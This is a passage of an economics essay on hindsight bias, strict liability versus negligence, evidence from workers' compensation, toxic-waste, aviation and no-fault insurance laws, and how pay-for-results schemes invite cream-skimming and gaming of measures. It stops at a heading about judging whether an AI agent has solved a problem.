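Agreement does not show that people are right, however. In five experiments, Baron and Hershey (1988, *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*) described medical decisions and gambles to students, who understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. The students still rated the thinking as better, or the decision-maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. The first experiment had only 20 participants, but Aiyer and colleagues (2023, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*) repeated it with 692 people and found the same bias.

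Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested something closer to a negligence trial, with a story modelled on the Buffalo flood. A city must decide whether to keep an operator at its drawbridge through the winter to raise it if ice and debris threaten to dam the river. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the expense is justified if the yearly chance of a flood exceeds 10 percent. Of the 25 students who heard the evidence as a planning decision, 24 percent would have hired the operator. Another 51 heard nearly the same evidence as a trial, after a flood had ruined a bakery, and 57 percent of them found the city liable for not hiring one. About half of the trial group also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to imagine other ways events could have gone, but these instructions made no difference.

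The study was small, its participants were students who did not deliberate, and a trial may invite blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. But the gap is wide, and earlier experiments had found hindsight bias in many other settings. Sunstein and colleagues report that making the victim's injury worse did not make the company's behaviour seem more outrageous, which seems to contradict this. In their cases, though, somebody had always been hurt. Hindsight bias may come mainly from learning that an accident happened, which every negligence jury knows, rather than from learning how badly someone was hurt.

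Kamin and Rachlinski expect parties who foresee such verdicts to overspend on safety, but this doesn't follow in their own example. If the real chance of a flood is 7 percent, an unattended bridge costs the city at most $70,000 a year in expected damages, even if every jury blames the city, and that is less than the operator costs. The bias leads to waste when a precaution leaves substantial risk in place but frees the party from liability for it. The haulage firm, which still causes $1,000 of expected harm per trip after both precautions, would pay $300 for a useless inspection if the certificate reliably satisfied juries. Under strict liability the certificate is worth nothing, because the firm pays for the accident anyway.

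### How much can one accident reveal?

An outcome gives some information about the risk that someone took, but the Columbia Law Review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts have never worked out systematically when to use it. Suppose one haulier has a 1 percent chance of an accident on each trip and another has a 2 percent chance. An observer who cannot tell which firm is which, and who sees one of their lorries crash, should think it twice as likely to belong to the more dangerous firm. If the lorry arrives safely, the observer learns almost nothing, because 99 percent of the safer firm's trips and 98 percent of the other firm's end that way.

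After a hundred trips each, the dangerous firm has the worse record only about 61 percent of the time. Otherwise the firms are tied or the safe one looks worse. After a thousand trips each, the figure rises to about 96 percent. But an official who judged each firm separately, calling it dangerous at fifteen or more accidents, would still condemn about 8 percent of safe firms and clear about 10 percent of dangerous ones. A lorry making one trip each working day takes about four years to make a thousand trips. If the risks were a hundred times smaller, the official would need a hundred thousand trips for the same confidence. An inspector who could see whether the driver had slept would need only one visit to identify the dangerous firm.

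A firm that knows its risk and can pay for the harm still has an incentive to reduce that risk, even though luck affects what happens on any given trip. At a 2 percent risk, it expects to pay twice as much as at 1 percent. But luck makes a firm's own record an unreliable guide to its risk. A manager who doesn't know the risk and relies on that record may send out tired drivers for years without an accident and conclude that rest is unnecessary.

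### Awards that are right only on average

Random errors in valuing harm weaken deterrence less than they appear to. The haulage firm does not know in advance whom it might hit. If accidents do $100,000 of harm on average and courts award $50,000 to half the victims and $150,000 to the rest, roughly at random, the firm expects to pay the same as if every award were exact. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, show that more accurate awards cannot change what injurers do to the extent that injurers did not know the harm in advance. The parties still gain from arguing over the figure, and often spend more on it than the added accuracy is worth to society.

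The result fails when the injurer can tell the cases apart beforehand. Suppose an accident does $180,000 of harm on the road through town and $20,000 on the bypass, and the risk is 1 percent on either road. Taking the bypass prevents $1,600 of expected harm and is worth the extra $500 in fuel. If courts award $100,000 for every accident, the firm expects to pay $1,000 on either road, so it drives through town to save the fuel. Kaplow and Shavell point out that accurate awards would also give a firm that did not know the difference in harm a reason to find out.

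Friehe finds that when victims differ and can also take care, the effect of average awards depends on how the court weights the different levels of harm, though some average does produce efficient care. Sunstein and colleagues worry that when awards vary widely, the risk of an enormous one makes cautious managers too careful. A firm with too few assets to pay the largest awards may instead take too little care.

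Underestimating harm can also weaken deterrence less than underestimating the injurer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* compares damages based on harm with damages that take away the injurer's gain. If an act brings someone $100 and does $1,000 of harm, damages based on harm still deter it when the court underestimates the harm by a fifth, because the injurer owes $800. With damages based on gain, the same percentage error leaves the injurer owing only $80, so the act is still profitable and goes ahead.

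Erratic jury awards are a smaller problem for deterrence than hindsight, because hindsight pushes verdicts in one direction. This is probably the best reason to trust findings of harm over findings about conduct, but it holds only where awards are about right on average, as they may well be for dented cars and most broken legs. For deaths, thinly spread losses and excluded economic losses, the errors also run mostly in one direction, towards paying too little.

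### Who decides what counts as harm?

A critic could accept all of this and still object that a legal finding of harm includes a judgment about which losses people may impose on each other. A bakery may lose as much business to a flood as to a better baker who opens next door. The law makes whoever carelessly caused the flood pay but lets the rival keep the customers, because most people think that competition is acceptable and flooding a neighbour is not. If sanctions for harm are supposed to correct bad values, they seem to depend on good values already being in place.

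The objection is right that people decide what counts as harm, but a finding of harm still differs from a judgment of conduct. A legislature or a line of precedents can settle in advance that broken legs count, without knowing who will break one or how, and people with very different values agree that they should. After an accident, the haulier cannot avoid the sanction by seeming conscientious, and the accidents may show that tired drivers cause more broken legs than anyone had supposed. The sanction therefore adds information about consequences that nobody had when they defined the harm.

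Measuring harm more accurately cannot correct a bad definition of harm. Before the American Civil War, courts in the slave states heard lawsuits over enslaved people who died through the carelessness of a railway or steamboat company. The courts treated the death as damage to property and ordered the company to pay the slaveholder. These awards gave companies a reason to be careful with the lives of enslaved people, but greater accuracy would only have brought the payments closer to the person's market price.

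## Did strict liability reduce accidents?

Governments don't assign liability rules at random, so economists use natural experiments to test whether the rules affect accidents. They compare accident rates in places, or for products, where the law changed with rates where it stayed the same.

Only some of these experiments compare strict liability with negligence. Others compare more liability with less, as when a legislature removes a defence that employers could raise in negligence cases, or stops injured people from suing at all. These studies can show whether people take more care when they expect to pay for accidents, but not whether requiring a court to find fault first makes a difference.

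### Factories and coal mines

At the start of the twentieth century, injured American workers had to prove that their employer had been negligent to get compensation. Even then, the employer could avoid paying by showing that the worker had also been careless or had knowingly accepted the danger, or that a fellow worker had caused the accident. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which made employers pay for almost every accident at work regardless of fault.

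Workers' compensation resembled strict liability, except that payments followed a fixed schedule and replaced at most two-thirds of lost wages. Total payments still rose. In *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) calculate that the family of a worker killed on the job could expect about half a year's earnings under negligence, and between two and eight years' earnings under the new laws in most states. Employers therefore faced a stricter rule and higher payments at the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate.

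In an early test published in 1976, James Chelius studied 26 states from 1900 to 1940. He counted deaths from machinery accidents, the only industrial deaths he found consistently recorded. According to Fishback and Kantor, he found that both workers' compensation and employers' liability laws reduced these deaths. The liability laws kept the negligence rule but weakened employers' defences. The main weakness is that Chelius divided deaths by each state's labour force, which is a poor guide to how many hours people spent near dangerous machines. When Buffum later added more control variables, some versions of the analysis showed a smaller fall in deaths that could have been due to chance.

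Fishback's own study of 23 coal-mining states from 1903 to 1930 had the opposite result. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28 percent higher death rate in the mines. Employers' liability laws were associated with a 20 percent higher rate, or one more death for every 965 men working an average year. These data are better than the machinery data because federal agencies recorded how much miners worked. More complete reporting of deaths could explain some of the rise, but Fishback and Kantor think miners also became less careful.

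Coal companies paid miners by the ton, so a miner earned nothing while he set props under the roof. Some miners finished loading the car before setting the props, and sometimes the roof fell on them. Under negligence law, a miner hurt this way was likely to get little or nothing, because the company could blame his own carelessness. Workers' compensation paid him even if he had been careless.

The companies did respond to their new costs by setting up first-aid teams and training their workers, partly because insurers charged safer mines less. But the condition of the roof changed constantly, and the man working under it could watch it far more easily than anyone else. A foreman might walk all day to visit sixty miners, while in a factory he could probably see sixty workers in two hours or watch them all from a catwalk. A factory company could also prevent many accidents just by putting guards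 around blades and gears. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors.

The miners show how compensation can make people somewhat less careful even when they risk serious injury. Each shortcut brought a little more pay and only a small chance of an accident, and only one accident in fifty to a hundred was fatal. Compensation made taking shortcuts slightly more attractive. Fishback and Kantor conclude that miners were certainly not worse off, since they chose to trade safety for earnings, but this follows only if the miners judged the risk correctly.

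The coal results are weak evidence about strict liability itself, because deaths rose nearly as much under employers' liability laws, which still required proof of fault, as under workers' compensation. In a separate sample that Buffum compiled, deaths rose 25 percent under employers' liability laws and 19 percent under workers' compensation. Both kinds of law made injured miners more likely to receive money, which may have mattered more than whether anyone had to prove negligence. Buffum also found that railway accidents fell after a federal law of 1906 weakened railway employers' defences. Like manufacturers, railways could prevent many accidents by improving their equipment.

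Moore and Viscusi (1989) studied a later period, using a 1982 household survey and new federal data on deaths at work. They estimate that fatality rates would be more than 20 percent higher without workers' compensation, and they attribute the difference to the insurance premiums that employers pay for it. But every state had workers' compensation by 1982, so the estimate extrapolates from differences in the size of benefits to a world without any. It also compares different levels of liability rather than strict liability with negligence. Fishback and Kantor report that most modern studies find more non-fatal injuries where benefits are higher. Some of the increase may be in reporting, and non-fatal injuries such as back pain are also easier to fake.

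### Toxic spills

American hazardous-waste laws offer a more direct comparison of strict liability with negligence. The federal Superfund law of 1980 made polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the worst sites, and states wrote their own laws for the rest. Twenty-seven states had strict liability in 1987 and forty had it by 1995, while the others required the state to prove negligence.

*Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) compared the number of chemical spills at industrial sites in each state from 1987 to 1995. States with strict liability generally had 30 to 70 percent more spills than negligence states with similar amounts of industry. After the researchers accounted for each state's mix of industries, the difference disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine.

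In states with strict liability, spills of acids, ammonia and chlorine rose with the number of plants that had fewer than 20 employees, but not with the number of larger plants. For a state with average numbers of small and large plants, the equations predicted 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, a difference that is not statistically clear. But states with strict liability had more plants of both sizes, and with their actual numbers of plants, the equations predicted 15.6 spills under strict liability and 11.9 under negligence.

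A simple comparison of states could also confuse cause and effect, because states with bad spill records have more reason to adopt strict liability. In *On and Off the Liability Bandwagon*, the same researchers suggest that states without strict liability may have had less money for environmental problems, or may not have wanted to discourage business. They tried to correct for such differences in a second study, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), which counted people injured in spills.

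Without any correction, a state with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as a similar state with negligence. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40 percent. Alberini and Austin then estimated how likely each state was to have strict liability, given its past spills, industries, politics and level of education. They used this probability in place of the actual law when comparing injuries. In this comparison, strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries as negligence. In the journal version, Alberini and Austin (2002) conclude that strict liability reduced both the frequency and the severity of releases.

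The result changes sign with the method, which is troubling. The two-stage method works only if the factors that predict a state's choice of law are otherwise unrelated to its current injuries. Past spills hardly meet this condition, because a state whose factories spilled a lot last year will probably see many spills this year under any law. That flaw alone would tend to make strict liability look worse, so it doesn't explain the favourable result, but it makes the size of the effect hard to trust. The researchers also could not compute the standard errors the method requires, so they used a simpler kind. When they looked only at states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by about 10 percent over five years, a much smaller effect than a halving.

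The study could also measure only what state laws added, because federal strict liability already applied to the worst sites in every state. States that adopted strict liability typically also let their environmental agencies issue orders to polluters, and those powers may explain part of any improvement.

The injury data also showed the pattern for small plants. In states with strict liability, a 1 percent increase in the number of small plants was associated with 1.24 percent more injuries, while the number of larger manufacturing plants had no clear association with injuries. In negligence states, injuries rose with the number of larger plants instead. Alberini and Austin suggest that companies facing strict liability moved dangerous work to small firms with little to lose in a lawsuit.

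For example, in 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and the plant's emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Federal regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 by then and never paid.

The Kepone case shows that a large company can move dangerous work out of reach of a penalty, but it doesn't show that state strict liability laws caused many companies to do so. If they had, small firms should have become more common in the states that adopted these laws. Alberini and Austin's first study found about the same proportion of small plants under both liability rules, and the national proportion rose only from 67 to 70 percent while strict liability spread. In a 2001 version of the second study, Austin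 and Alberini say that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without becoming more numerous. Small firms might also have taken less care than large ones, even if no work moved between them. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart. They also record a plant's number of workers rather than its owner's wealth, and a plant with 15 workers may belong to a very rich company.

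### Old aeroplanes

Miners may have become less careful once they could count on compensation, but their employers' behaviour changed at the same time. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) uses an American aviation law to study victims' behaviour almost in isolation.

Before 1994, someone hurt in a small aeroplane could sue the manufacturer even if it had built the plane decades earlier, and thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old. This applied immediately to about 65 percent of the fleet, and to other planes as they passed that age. Manufacturers had already designed and built these planes, so the law could do little to change how safe they were. Any sudden change in accidents would have to come mainly from how owners and pilots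 behaved.

In the researchers' preferred estimate, the loss of the right to sue reduced a plane's chance of an accident in a given year, initially 0.74 percent, by about 11 percent. They found almost the same effect among planes that turned 18 after the law had passed. When they repeated the analysis as if the law had taken effect in 1987, they found no fall. A narrower comparison of 17-year-old with 19-year-old planes suggested a fall of about 15 percent, but this could have been due to chance. The reduction is 13.6 percent in the paper's final version, according to Tabarrok's Marginal Revolution post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

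Pilots and owners flew the exempted planes much less at night, when accidents are more often fatal, and retired more of them from active use. Pilots also became more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans, though the evidence for this comes from planes that had accidents, which may not be typical. Pilots already had their own lives at stake, but losing the right to sue the manufacturer could still matter to them because only about a fifth of accidents in 1993 killed anyone. Passengers who could no longer sue the manufacturer could still sue the pilot, which may have given pilots another reason to be careful.

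Helland and Tabarrok chose a setting in which the manufacturer could do very little, and they measured liability's effect on the people it protects. They did not measure whether the threat of lawsuits makes manufacturers design safer planes, which is the usual argument for product liability. Their findings therefore do not show that strict product liability increases accidents overall.

The law mostly affected how many planes manufacturers made. Cessna and Beech had stopped making small aircraft because of liability, and both resumed soon after the law passed. This fits the prediction that strict liability reduces the amount of a risky activity. But when fewer new planes are made, people may just keep flying old ones, and lower production isn't necessarily better.

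Legal scholars also disagree about whether product liability makes products safer. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that product liability may not be worth its high legal costs for widely sold products. They reason that manufacturers already have strong reasons to be careful, because customers avoid brands with a bad reputation and regulators set safety standards. Goldberg and Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They consider the evidence too weak to show that liability adds little to safety, and they object to judging the law only by its costs and benefits, since it also gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer to account. The aircraft study can't settle the argument about safety, because it holds the manufacturer's design fixed.

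### Drivers who could no longer sue each other

Despite their similar names, no-fault motor insurance and no-fault workers' compensation have opposite effects on the people who cause accidents. Workers' compensation makes employers pay even if they did nothing wrong. Under no-fault motor insurance, injured drivers claim from their own insurers, and the law limits their right to sue a careless driver who hit them, so the driver at fault is liable for less than under negligence.

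By 1975, sixteen American states had adopted no-fault laws, which restrict lawsuits over car accidents. Landes found in 1982 that road deaths had increased under these laws, but other researchers who repeated the analysis with more years of data found the opposite. One problem was that states usually made insurance compulsory when they restricted lawsuits. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2003) separated the two effects by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance without restricting lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they estimate that the limits on liability raised traffic deaths by about 6 percent.

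Cohen and Dehejia's study compares reduced liability with negligence, so it doesn't test strict liability. Its main weakness is that states chose their own laws. Cohen and Dehejia found that recent changes in deaths did not predict which states would adopt no-fault, which reduces this concern, but legislators may have acted on trends that the data don't capture.

Insurance can also weaken the effect of liability on drivers, since the insurer pays for the accidents they cause. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that when the share of uninsured drivers falls by one percentage point, deaths rise by about 2 percent. This looks too large, because if 1 percent of drivers cause about 1 percent of deaths, buying insurance would have to triple the number of deaths they cause. The researchers suggest that drivers who buy insurance only when the law requires it may be unusually dangerous, but it is still safer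 to rely on the direction of the effect than on its size. *On the Road Again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, similarly found higher traffic death rates where the law required drivers to carry more insurance.

### What the evidence supports

| Change in law | Comparison | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' liability laws | More liability against less, under negligence | Fewer in factories and on railways, more in coal mines |
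| Workers' compensation | Strict liability with higher payments, against negligence | Probably fewer in factories, more in coal mines |
| Higher workers' compensation benefits | More liability against less, under a strict rule | Fewer deaths, but probably more reported injuries |
| State hazardous-waste laws | Strict liability against negligence | More or fewer, depending on the method |
| Aircraft cut-off at 18 years | No liability against strict liability, with designs fixed | Fewer |
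| No-fault motor insurance | Less liability against negligence | Probably more |

There is fairly good evidence that people respond to who pays for accidents. Drivers seem to take less care when nobody can sue them, and pilots take more when they can't sue the manufacturer. These effects are mostly modest, from 5 to 30 percent. They appear even among people who risked injury themselves, which suggests that fear of injury alone doesn't determine how careful people are.

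There is much less evidence that strict liability prevents more accidents than negligence does. The state hazardous-waste laws come closest to a clean comparison, but the result depends on how researchers model each state's choice between the two rules. Workers' compensation changed the amount of money at stake along with the rule, so the effect of the rule is hard to isolate. None of these studies covers accidents after 2006.

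None of them measures the precautions that courts can't see, which are the source of strict liability's theoretical advantage. If a haulage firm gave its drivers more time to sleep, the data would show only slightly fewer crashes, and a researcher could not tell whether the cause was rested drivers, better brakes or fewer trips.

Making employers pay for injuries seems to have reduced accidents in industries where employers controlled the danger, as with factory machines and railway equipment, but not where safety depended on what workers did out of their employers' sight. Strict liability is therefore most promising when victims can do little to protect themselves and the injurer has enough money to pay.

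## What happens when people are paid by results?

An outcome-based contract can reward unseen effort, much as strict liability rewards precautions that a court can't observe. A school paid for what its pupils learn has a reason to teach well even when no inspector is visiting. Economists have studied such contracts since the 1970s, and their theory explains both why results are worth paying for and why paying for them often goes wrong.

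### Paying for evidence of effort

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, considers an employer who can see a worker's results, which depend partly on luck, but not her effort. If the worker didn't mind risk, the employer could let her bear the full gain or loss from her work, and she would choose the right amount of effort. Strict liability relies on the same reasoning. But most people dislike risk and want higher average pay if their income depends on luck. The employer therefore has to weigh stronger incentives against the higher pay needed for the worker to accept more risk.

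Holmström asked when an employer who already observes the result, x, should let pay depend on a further signal, y, such as a supervisor's impression. Let a be the worker's effort and f(x, y; a) the probability of seeing x and y together. The signal is useless if this probability splits into two parts:

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Effort appears only in the part that contains x, so someone who knows the result learns nothing more about effort from the signal. Holmström proved that in every other case some contract that uses the signal makes both sides better off, even if the signal is very noisy, as long as it costs nothing to collect.

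One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. If the machine has a part he can't service, his employer should find out which part failed and pay him more if it was that one. Similarly, farm workers shouldn't be held responsible for a crop that a natural disaster destroyed. A later paper, *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, notes that economists came to regard this result as the most robust in the field, and that researchers have used it to judge whether companies pay their chief executives sensibly.

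The result counts somewhat against paying for outcomes alone. If even casual supervision reveals something about effort, a contract that ignores it makes the worker's pay depend more on luck than it needs to. Strict liability likewise exposes people to unnecessary luck by ignoring evidence about care. A large haulage firm can absorb the cost of an unlucky crash, but a self-employed driver might prefer a rule that took his clean brake record into account.

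### Work that nobody measures

The worker in the 1979 model has only one task. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes how his work moved from narrow models of performance pay to a broader view in which employees have several tasks. The central paper, Holmström and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), starts from a dispute about paying teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to focus on what the tests covered and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

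A hypothetical employment adviser shows how this can happen. She willingly works eight hours a day for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she divides her time. One hour of phoning employers gets one client a job. If she also spends an hour training the client, the job lasts and is worth $200 to him. Without training he soon loses it, and it is worth $20. Her employer asks her to train and place four clients a day, and she does, which produces $800 of benefit.

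Now her employer adds a bonus of $10 for each placement. Phoning pays $10 an hour and training pays nothing, so she stops training. The bonus also leads her to work ten hours instead of eight. Placements rise from four to ten a day, but the benefit to clients falls from $800 to $200. A larger bonus would only make her phone for longer.

This example is extreme because the adviser has no preference between the tasks, so even a tiny bonus changes everything she does. Holmström and Milgrom also give a more general formula. If the worker bears no risk, the best bonus for an extra hour of measured work is

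B₁ − kB₂

where B₁ is the value of that hour, B₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both kinds of work are worth $50 an hour and k is 0.8, the bonus should be $10 rather than $50. If the unmeasured work is worth $70 an hour, the formula gives a negative number, and the employer should pay no bonus at all. But k can also be negative, because doing one task sometimes makes the other easier. If teaching children to read also makes it easier to teach them to think, a school should reward reading scores more generously.

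Holmström and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why so many people earn fixed wages even when their employers have good measures of output. They also point to fast-food chains, where franchisees own their outlets and keep at least 90 percent of sales after royalties. The manager of a similar company-owned outlet typically receives no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who lets the outlet deteriorate loses part of its value, but a manager paid on this month's sales would lose nothing. Strong incentives are therefore safer when the person who receives them also bears the consequences that the contract leaves out.

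### Choosing easy cases

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery. It added figures for individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing similar reports in November of that year. The states did not pay hospitals for good results, but a poor rating could damage a surgeon's reputation and drive patients away.

Earlier studies found that the quality of bypass surgery in New York had improved dramatically, but they mostly examined patients who had received the operation, and surgeons could choose whom to operate on. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues instead followed elderly Americans admitted with heart attacks from 1987 to 1994, whether or not they later had surgery. Hospitals can't easily turn away heart attack patients, so the reports were unlikely to change who belonged to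 this group. The researchers compared trends in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states.

Bypass patients in the two states became about 4 to 5 percent healthier, judging by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year, but heart attack patients did not. The number of bypass operations rose only among heart attack patients who had not been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. Among those who had, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 9.4 percent, and second heart attacks also became more common. The estimated effect on their death rate depends on when the researchers assume that New York's reports took effect.

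The reports also had a benefit, because more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have treated them better. Even so, Dranove and colleagues conclude that the reports did more harm than good in the short run. Their study covers only two states and spans only a few years, which is too little time for weak surgical departments to improve or close. In a separate survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier patients.

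### The limits of risk adjustment

Both states had tried to prevent this with risk adjustment. Analysts use records of earlier patients to estimate how likely a patient is to die, given their age and illnesses. They add up these probabilities for all of a surgeon's patients to get an expected number of deaths, and compare it with the actual number. A surgeon who takes sicker patients has a higher expected number, so they shouldn't look worse for it.

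The adjustment can include only what the records contain. Suppose the formula gives a group of diabetic patients a 4 percent risk of death, but a surgeon can see that half of them have a 2 percent risk and the other half 6 percent. If she operates only on the healthier half, 2 percent of her patients will die when the formula predicts 4 percent, and she will look twice as good as an equally skilled colleague who accepts everyone.

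Better records would reduce this problem, but Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why surgeons might still avoid sick patients. Good and bad surgeons may get similar results with healthy patients but very different results with sick ones, so a bad surgeon can hide her lack of skill by treating healthy patients. Surgeons may also fear bad luck. If a surgeon does 100 operations a year, each additional death raises her death rate by one percentage point. If sick patients make her results less predictable, she may refuse them even when the formula is right on average.

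Another approach is to pay more for harder cases. Britain's Work Programme, which ran from 2011 to 2017, paid contractors mainly when long-term unemployed people found jobs and kept them. The maximum fee ranged from about £3,800 for a young jobseeker to about £13,700 for some people who had long received sickness benefits. But people within each category still differed, and contractors could concentrate on those most likely to find work and neglect the others, which became known as "parking". In 2014 the National Audit Office reported that contractors planned to spend about half as much on each person in the harder groups as they had proposed in their bids. The higher fee evidently didn't make up for how unlikely these people were to find jobs.

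### When cream-skimming matters less than the measure

Cream-skimming means raising measured results by choosing easy cases over hard ones. The best evidence on the harm it does comes from an American training programme for disadvantaged workers under the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982. More than 600 local centres ran the training, and those that met their targets could receive as much as 20 to 30 percent on top of their regular budgets. Officials adjusted the targets for local conditions and the types of people served. The targets mostly measured trainees' jobs and wages at the end of training, not whether trainees were better off than they would have been without it.

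An experiment at 16 centres measured the effect of offering training by randomly refusing it to some accepted applicants. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Review of Recent Pilot, Demonstration, Research, and Evaluation Initiatives* (2003), an offer of training raised earnings over the next 30 months by an average of $1,837 for women and $1,599 for men.

Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used the experiment to examine what happens if centres choose the applicants most likely to find work anyway. For women, the gain from training was about the same across most of the range of earnings, though it was zero for the lowest fifth. Selecting stronger applicants would therefore neither waste nor save much money, although it might be unfair to the people left out. This estimate assumes that training doesn't change how people rank by earnings,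 which nobody can check because the same person's earnings can't be observed both with and without training.

Staff also didn't always follow the incentives. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with *low* expected earnings, apparently because they wanted to help the neediest.

A more serious problem was that the measures did not track how much people gained from training. Heckman and colleagues sorted participants into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and training centre, and checked whether the groups with the best jobs and wages soon after training had also gained most from it. The correlation was essentially zero, and many of the individual relationships were negative. One likely reason is that good training encourages people to get more education, which lowers their earnings at first. A centre could therefore meet its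 targets honestly, without turning anyone away, and still direct its effort to people who gained little.

### Choosing when to count

The training centres could also improve their results by choosing when to report them. Under an earlier programme, centres kept some unemployed people on their books for two or three years after their last contact, so that they never counted as failures. From the start of the new programme, the Department of Labor required centres to close the case of anyone who had received no services for 90 days.

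The centres adapted by choosing when to close each case, as Courty and Marschke (2003) describe in *Making Government Accountable*. If a trainee had a job on the last day of training, the centre usually closed her case then, before she could lose the job. If she had no job, it waited until she found one or the 90 days ran out. If centres had been required to report on the last day of training, their employment rates would have been about 20 percent lower.

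Many centres therefore ended the financial year with open cases for unemployed former trainees. A centre just above its target tended to hold these cases over until the following year. One that was comfortably above the target, or too far below to reach it, closed them at once and started the new year without them. The trainees' needs do not easily explain this pattern.

*An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (Courty and Marschke, 2004) found that the centres' manipulation of their figures hurt the programme's true goal, as well as making its statistics misleading. Trainees gained least at the centres that manipulated most, perhaps because keeping track of dates took staff time away from training. Some of the difference may instead arise because badly run centres are more inclined to manipulate their figures.

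Around 1990 the Department of Labor began to measure employment three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke later surveyed administrators at the centres from the experiment. Nine of the eleven who answered these questions said that caseworkers began monitoring people until the new date. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and caseworkers pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. The administrators said they did not contact clients after that. Some of this help may have kept people in work beyond the third month, so the new measure was probably an improvement, but it also shifted much of the centres' attention from the old measurement date to the new one.

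Measures can lose their value once money depends on them. Courty and Marschke's *A General Test of Gaming* proposes detecting gaming by comparing how well a measure tracks the real goal before and after it begins to count towards rewards. In a public organisation, they found signs that the measure tracked the goal less well afterwards. Randomised evidence is rarer, but one experiment, *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, varied the timing of sales bonuses at 294 car dealerships. Paying bonuses in advance, so that missing a target felt like a loss, appears to have done substantial harm, although the estimates are imprecise. The researchers show that stronger incentives to game the targets could explain the harm.

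*Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, the final chapter of a 2011 book by the economists who studied the training programme, advises governments to expect to revise their rules regularly, because staff keep learning how to exploit them.

### Better scores and uncertain health

In 2004 Britain began paying family doctors for meeting targets in its Quality and Outcomes Framework, which soon provided up to a quarter of a practice's income. Many targets were for steps in treatment, such as recording blood pressure, and others were for results, such as lowering it. Practices met nearly all of them. Campbell and colleagues, who followed a sample of English practices, reported in 2009 that care for asthma and diabetes at first improved faster under the scheme. By 2007 the improvement had slowed, and aspects of care that earned no payment had worsened for patients with asthma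 or heart disease, as the multitask theory predicts.

Better scores also did not clearly mean fewer deaths. In 2016 Ryan and colleagues compared deaths in Britain from the targeted diseases with deaths in a weighted combination of other rich countries. Britain had about 4 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people than expected from the comparison, but the estimate was uncertain enough that the true effect could have been zero. Some of the treatments may take longer to save lives than the study lasted, and doctors were already improving care before the payments began.

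Since 2012 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, has reduced payments to hospitals where too many patients with conditions such as heart failure and pneumonia are readmitted within 30 days. Readmissions fell, but at about the same time hospitals began to list more diagnoses on their claims, after a technical change in billing allowed it. This made patients look sicker, so the risk-adjusted rate would fall even if the same number of people came back. Ody and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about half of the apparent improvement came from this change.

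A hospital can also avoid a readmission by sending home a returning patient who needs to be admitted. Two 2018 studies of Medicare records reached different conclusions about whether the penalties increased deaths. Wadhera and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days of discharge rose among patients with heart failure and pneumonia, but not among those with heart attacks. Khera and colleagues found no rise that they could attribute to the penalties. Deaths after heart failure were already increasing before the policy, so the penalties' effect depends on how much of the later increase would have happened without them. The penalty applied to readmissions, and a death at home did not count as one.

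### A result that was hard to game

The world's first social impact bond began at Peterborough prison in England in 2010. Investors paid for mentoring and practical help for men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. They would be repaid only if the scheme cut reconvictions by 10 percent in one group of about 1,000 men, or by 7.5 percent across two such groups. The measured reduction across both groups was 9 percent, so the investors got their money back with a modest return.

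Every eligible man released from the prison counted under the contract, even if he refused help, so the charities that ran the service could not improve their figures by choosing promising clients. The measure was the number of reconvictions in the year after release, not just whether a man had any, so the charities had a reason to keep helping someone who had already reoffended once. The figures came from police records that the charities did not control, and independent evaluators compared them with the records of similar men from other prisons. Nationwide changes in crime or policing would affect both groups.

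For the comparison, the evaluators matched men on their criminal histories and other recorded details, but the records did not show who had a home or a drug problem. Reconviction figures also leave out unsolved crimes. Careful measurement made the scheme slow, and the final result arrived only in 2017. The training programme's officials had chosen quick measures partly because a proper comparison took years and cost millions of dollars.

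### Who decides that an AI agent has solved a problem?

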